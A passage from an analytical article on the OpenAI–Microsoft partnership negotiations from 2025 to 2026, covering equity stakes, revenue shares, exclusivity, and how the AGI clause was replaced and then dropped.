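At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion, the stakes in the Financial Times range were worth between $60 billion and $147 billion. According to Siegler, the top of the range may have come from the old contract, which entitled Microsoft to roughly 49 percent of profits once it had recovered its investment. He thought OpenAI would never accept such a large stake, and argued that Microsoft should not want one because it would attract more attention from regulators.

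OpenAI's reported offer of a 33 percent stake looks less arbitrary when compared with Microsoft's profit ceiling. The stake was worth about $99 billion, slightly more than the $92 billion that Microsoft could originally have earned under the ceiling. OpenAI might have called this a fair exchange because Microsoft would immediately get shares, which could rise in value without limit, in place of profits that OpenAI had not yet made. But the profit ceiling was growing by 20 percent a year, and Microsoft could not count on selling such a large stake at the price that private investors had paid.

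The size of Microsoft's stake was only part of the negotiation. OpenAI also wanted to cut the revenue share sharply and end Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute its models, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft increasingly mistrust each other as tensions rise*. OpenAI's internal projections implied that Microsoft could receive about $35 billion by 2030 if the share stayed at 20 percent. A person who had discussed the talks with Microsoft executives told the Financial Times that the stock market cared more about Microsoft's revenue than about its stake in OpenAI. If Microsoft's executives shared that view, a few extra percentage points of equity would not have made up for the lost revenue.

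### Leaks as bargaining moves

OpenAI's antitrust threat and Microsoft's willingness to walk away became public within three days of each other. Siegler thought the antitrust move was "just a threat" to bring Microsoft to the negotiating table, and the willingness to walk away was Microsoft's reply. Axios likewise wrote that both companies were eager to show they had other plans and would "play rough" if necessary. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat".

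The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Journalists often call the other side after a competitor publishes a story, and people close to Microsoft may only have been responding to such calls. Employees, investors and advisers also leak for their own reasons, without a chief executive telling them to.

If a leak was deliberate, it was probably meant to reach more than the other company, because OpenAI could have threatened Microsoft privately. A story about antitrust could have interested regulators without OpenAI having to file anything. A story about Microsoft's patience could have reassured its shareholders and worried OpenAI's investors. Either company could also deny its story later, so leaking committed it to little.

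The reports are therefore better evidence of what people on each side wanted others to believe than of what either company would have done. The failed Windsurf deal is more informative because it was a real setback for OpenAI, which wanted the company, apparently could not get the exception it needed, and lost it to others. That makes it more believable that Microsoft was prepared to hold out for better terms elsewhere in the talks.

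Anonymous sources can also contradict one another. On 18 June, the Financial Times described the AGI clause as likely to disappear from the contract, but a week later The Information reported that OpenAI was refusing to drop it. Both reports could have been accurate if OpenAI was still holding out for something in return. Axios also had to correct its story, which had described OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf as complete.

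The main on-the-record statement was a joint one from OpenAI and Microsoft, which Reuters quoted in its story on the AGI clause. The companies had first given it to the Journal the week before, and the Financial Times had also printed it. They expressed optimism, described a "long-term, productive partnership that has delivered amazing AI tools for everyone" and said that talks were continuing. They did not deny any of the Journal's claims. The statement confirms that negotiations were under way but offers little evidence of how they were going, since the companies reused it whatever the story was about.

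The Financial Times' sources, who said Microsoft was ready to stop talking, also said that the companies were meeting every day, that Microsoft was acting in "good faith" and that both sides hoped to reach an agreement. These claims are compatible, because Microsoft could negotiate seriously and still be willing to leave if OpenAI's offer was worse than the existing contract. A reader who doubts the threat does have some reason to doubt the reassurance, since both came from the same people. Axios' sources close to both companies were also hopeful, which suggests that the public threats had not stopped the private negotiations.

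## What the companies agreed in October 2025 and April 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a nonbinding memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025, the first public result of their talks. In a three-sentence joint statement, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft said they were still working on a definitive agreement and gave no terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* took this as a sign that the old disagreements remained. It also noted that OpenAI had committed to buying $300 billion of computing power from Oracle and would need to raise enormous sums to pay for it.

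The definitive agreement followed on 28 October. Microsoft consented to the restructuring, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California said they would not oppose it. OpenAI could then collect the money that SoftBank and other investors had made conditional on the change, as Nolan reported in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025).

### What Microsoft's stake was worth

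Microsoft's capped claim on profits became a stake of roughly 27 percent in the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, compared with $300 billion in June.

Microsoft's 27 percent stake would have been 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. If OpenAI calculated both percentages in the same way, the investors in those rounds received about 17 percent of the company (1 − 27 ÷ 32.5). The 32.5 percent is close to the 33 percent that OpenAI had reportedly proposed in June, and far below the 49 percent at the top of the range under discussion. So OpenAI seems to have got roughly the split it wanted, if its June proposal also left out the new investors. If the proposal included them, Microsoft accepted six percentage points less than OpenAI had proposed.

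Microsoft still did well, because its shares were already worth $135 billion, more than the $92 billion it could have earned under the original profit ceiling. Even if the ceiling's 20 percent annual increase applied to the whole amount, the ceiling would have taken a little over two years to reach $135 billion, and Microsoft would have earned that much only if OpenAI made enough profit.

The value of Microsoft's shares was also uncapped. By June 2026, further funding had reduced its stake to about 25 percent, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). But OpenAI had raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. At that valuation, Microsoft's stake would be worth about $213 billion, although it might not be able to sell so large a stake at that price.

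### The expert panel

Under the October agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. Nolan called this a win for Microsoft. The panel apparently could not act until OpenAI made a declaration, so it protected Microsoft against a false claim of AGI but could not have forced OpenAI to acknowledge AGI it had actually built.

The companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. If the experts had to apply the old definition, a panel of AI optimists might have read its vague wording differently from a panel of labour economists. But OpenAI would have had to persuade people outside the company before it gained anything, a big change from a vote by its own directors.

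### Rights to models and research

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032. They include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI did not describe. These terms gave Microsoft most of what it had wanted from the talks.

Research was a separate category, defined as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft would keep its rights to these methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The category excluded model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft would not lose its rights to those then.

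However, research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. If OpenAI had reached AGI and kept its best system in-house, Microsoft might have had no right to it, even though its licence covered models built after AGI. Nolan reads the terms as denying Microsoft the weights of research models from the start. OpenAI's wording suggests that Microsoft had at least some rights to these models until verification or 2030, but the published summary is too short to show which reading is right.

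The licence excludes OpenAI's consumer hardware, including devices from io, the start-up that Microsoft had reportedly already agreed to exempt. The announcement contains no similar exception for software companies that OpenAI buys, so another deal like the one for Windsurf could presumably face the same problem.

### Payments, computing and Microsoft's own AGI work

OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period. OpenAI announced no other end date, so it still had a reason to seek verification, especially since the payments would grow with its sales. Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

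OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, more than ten times the revenue Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that this was a "major concession" but that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing anyway. The commitment also made Microsoft more financially dependent on OpenAI. Microsoft later disclosed a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, 45 percent of it from OpenAI, as Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI's share was about $281 billion, and the company was not yet profitable.

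OpenAI also announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" supports the Wall Street Journal's report that the old contract restricted such work. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to build AGI before OpenAI declared it, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models. OpenAI said these limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they probably did not constrain Microsoft much at first.

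### February and April 2026

Four months later, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business, AWS, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The deal raised the question of how exclusive Microsoft's rights were. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the October terms still applied (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and revenue share, and the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it stayed the same.

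According to the statement, the companies' agreements had always allowed for partnerships like the one with Amazon. But Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the model handles each request without remembering earlier ones. The companies may have disagreed more than the statement suggests. Siegler writes in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence* that Microsoft had threatened to sue over the Amazon deal, though it never did.

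On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still reach Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Siegler puts that share at 20 percent.

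The cap could save OpenAI a lot of money if its sales grow quickly. At a 20 percent revenue share, OpenAI would reach the reported $38 billion limit after $190 billion of revenue, an average of about $40 billion a year from April 2026 through 2030. It would owe no share of sales after reaching the limit, which would happen sooner if payments made before April 2026 also count.

Siegler thinks the amendment was mainly about Amazon, which had a cloud event planned for the following day. In his account, Microsoft let OpenAI sell through a competitor's cloud, and OpenAI finally gave up the AGI clause in return. The companies said only that they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. The exchange makes sense, though, because Anthropic was winning business customers partly because they could buy its models from several clouds, and Microsoft, as a large shareholder in OpenAI, would benefit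 if OpenAI could do the same.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board, though Microsoft had to approve a separate profit test | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | No mention of AGI |
| IP rights | Licence to 2030, which AGI could cut short | Models and products through 2032, research until verified AGI or through 2030 | Models and products through 2032, no mention of research |
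| Revenue share | Reportedly 20 percent, with no announced cap | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive licence and exclusive resale through Azure | Exclusive licence and Azure API exclusivity until AGI | Non-exclusive licence, with new products on Azure first |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly off limits until 2030 | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's IP | No mention |

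### What might still depend on AGI

Commentators quickly concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Willison inferred this from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with the caveat "as far as I can tell", and Foley read it the same way. The other changes support this reading. Under the October agreement, AGI would have ended the revenue share, the exclusive licence and Azure's API exclusivity. The April amendment gave the revenue share a fixed end date and removed both kinds of exclusivity, so a declaration of AGI could no longer affect any of them.

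The status of research IP is less clear. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods could end early if the panel verified AGI, but the April announcement mentions neither research nor the panel. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, writes that there is now "no independent panel", which goes further than the published terms. The companies may have abolished the panel, or they may have left the research provision in place. If the provision remains, a verified declaration in 2027, for example, would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods about three years early. It is also unclear whether the computing limits on Microsoft's own models remain, since they applied only until OpenAI declared AGI.

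*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), a report from July 2026, almost certainly describes the April amendment, though it presents the changes as a new revision. Every term it lists matches April's, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030. Microsoft's annual report, which includes a share count from 23 July, mentions changes to the partnership only in October 2025 and April 2026.

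### Brockman says AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can carry out long tasks inside other software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

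When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This is the best public evidence that the April amendment removed the whole clause, including the part about research. But Brockman was answering offhand at a press briefing and may have been thinking only of the payments and the licence.

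Suppose OpenAI's board had formally declared that Astra was AGI. The consequences would have depended on which contract was in force.

- **Before October 2025:** OpenAI could have tried to withhold Astra and later models from Microsoft, which could have sued. How much OpenAI could withhold depends on the disputed relationship between the AGI test and the profit test. The directors would have had a much easier time defending their good faith than with a coding agent in 2025, because Astra can do a far wider range of work and OpenAI's own president believed it was AGI.
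- **Under the October 2025 terms:** The declaration would have gone to the expert panel. If the panel had verified it, OpenAI would have stopped owing new revenue share, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity and its rights to research methods. Microsoft would have kept access to Astra itself through 2032. The computing limits on Microsoft's own models might have ended as soon as OpenAI made the declaration, since the published wording does not require verification for that.
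- **After April 2026:** Microsoft's payments and its licence for models and products would have stayed the same. At most, it might have lost its rights to research methods, if that provision and the panel still exist.

Brockman's personal opinion would not have triggered any of this, because both earlier versions depended on a decision by OpenAI itself. He didn't call his opinion a declaration when the reporter gave him the chance.

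Under the old contract, Microsoft's lawyers would still have wanted to know whether the remark meant a declaration was coming, and OpenAI's could later have cited it as evidence of an honest belief. Brockman could speak much more freely than Altman had in February 2025, when Altman added his footnote about the contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without consequence.

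OpenAI did not try to show that Astra met the contract's old definition. Its launch materials included near-perfect scores on difficult mathematics and puzzle tests, but Tech Trenches pointed out that they left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A GDPval score would have been more relevant to the definition than a mathematics score, though even a good one would not have proved that Astra was AGI, because the test uses single tasks and most jobs involve work that continues for months.

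### Whether the clause was worth keeping

The journalist Steven Levy argued in July 2025 for keeping the clause as a public marker of AGI. The events of September 2026 make that idea more attractive than it may have seemed then. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have had to submit a formal claim to outside experts to get the contractual benefits of AGI. Now its president can announce an AGI era without anyone having to check the claim. Field noted in April that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. If AGI matters as much as OpenAI's Charter suggests, the public has an interest in knowing when a company thinks it has built it, and why.

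However, the marker would have been only partly public. The companies never published the panel's criteria or promised to publish its reasoning, and OpenAI could have avoided the process by not declaring that it had reached AGI.

Willison criticised the clause's wording, arguing that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's. The Decoder noted that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement that relied on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time comes. Putting off the definition would be a terrible way to decide whether one company owes another billions of dollars, though it may be reasonable in a research programme.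 A judge can apply an end date of 2030 and a fixed cap without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

The clause also meant that OpenAI stood to gain financially if the world accepted that AGI had arrived, while Microsoft stood to gain if it did not. One of WIRED's sources suggested that OpenAI held back its "Five Levels" paper partly because of the Microsoft partnership. If so, the clause discouraged the kind of public measurement that a marker of AGI would need.

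The companies were probably right to take AGI out of a commercial contract, but they put nothing in its place. A government or the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could set up a panel to examine claims of AGI and publish its reasons. The panel would still have to decide what AGI means, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would lose access or revenue because of its answer.
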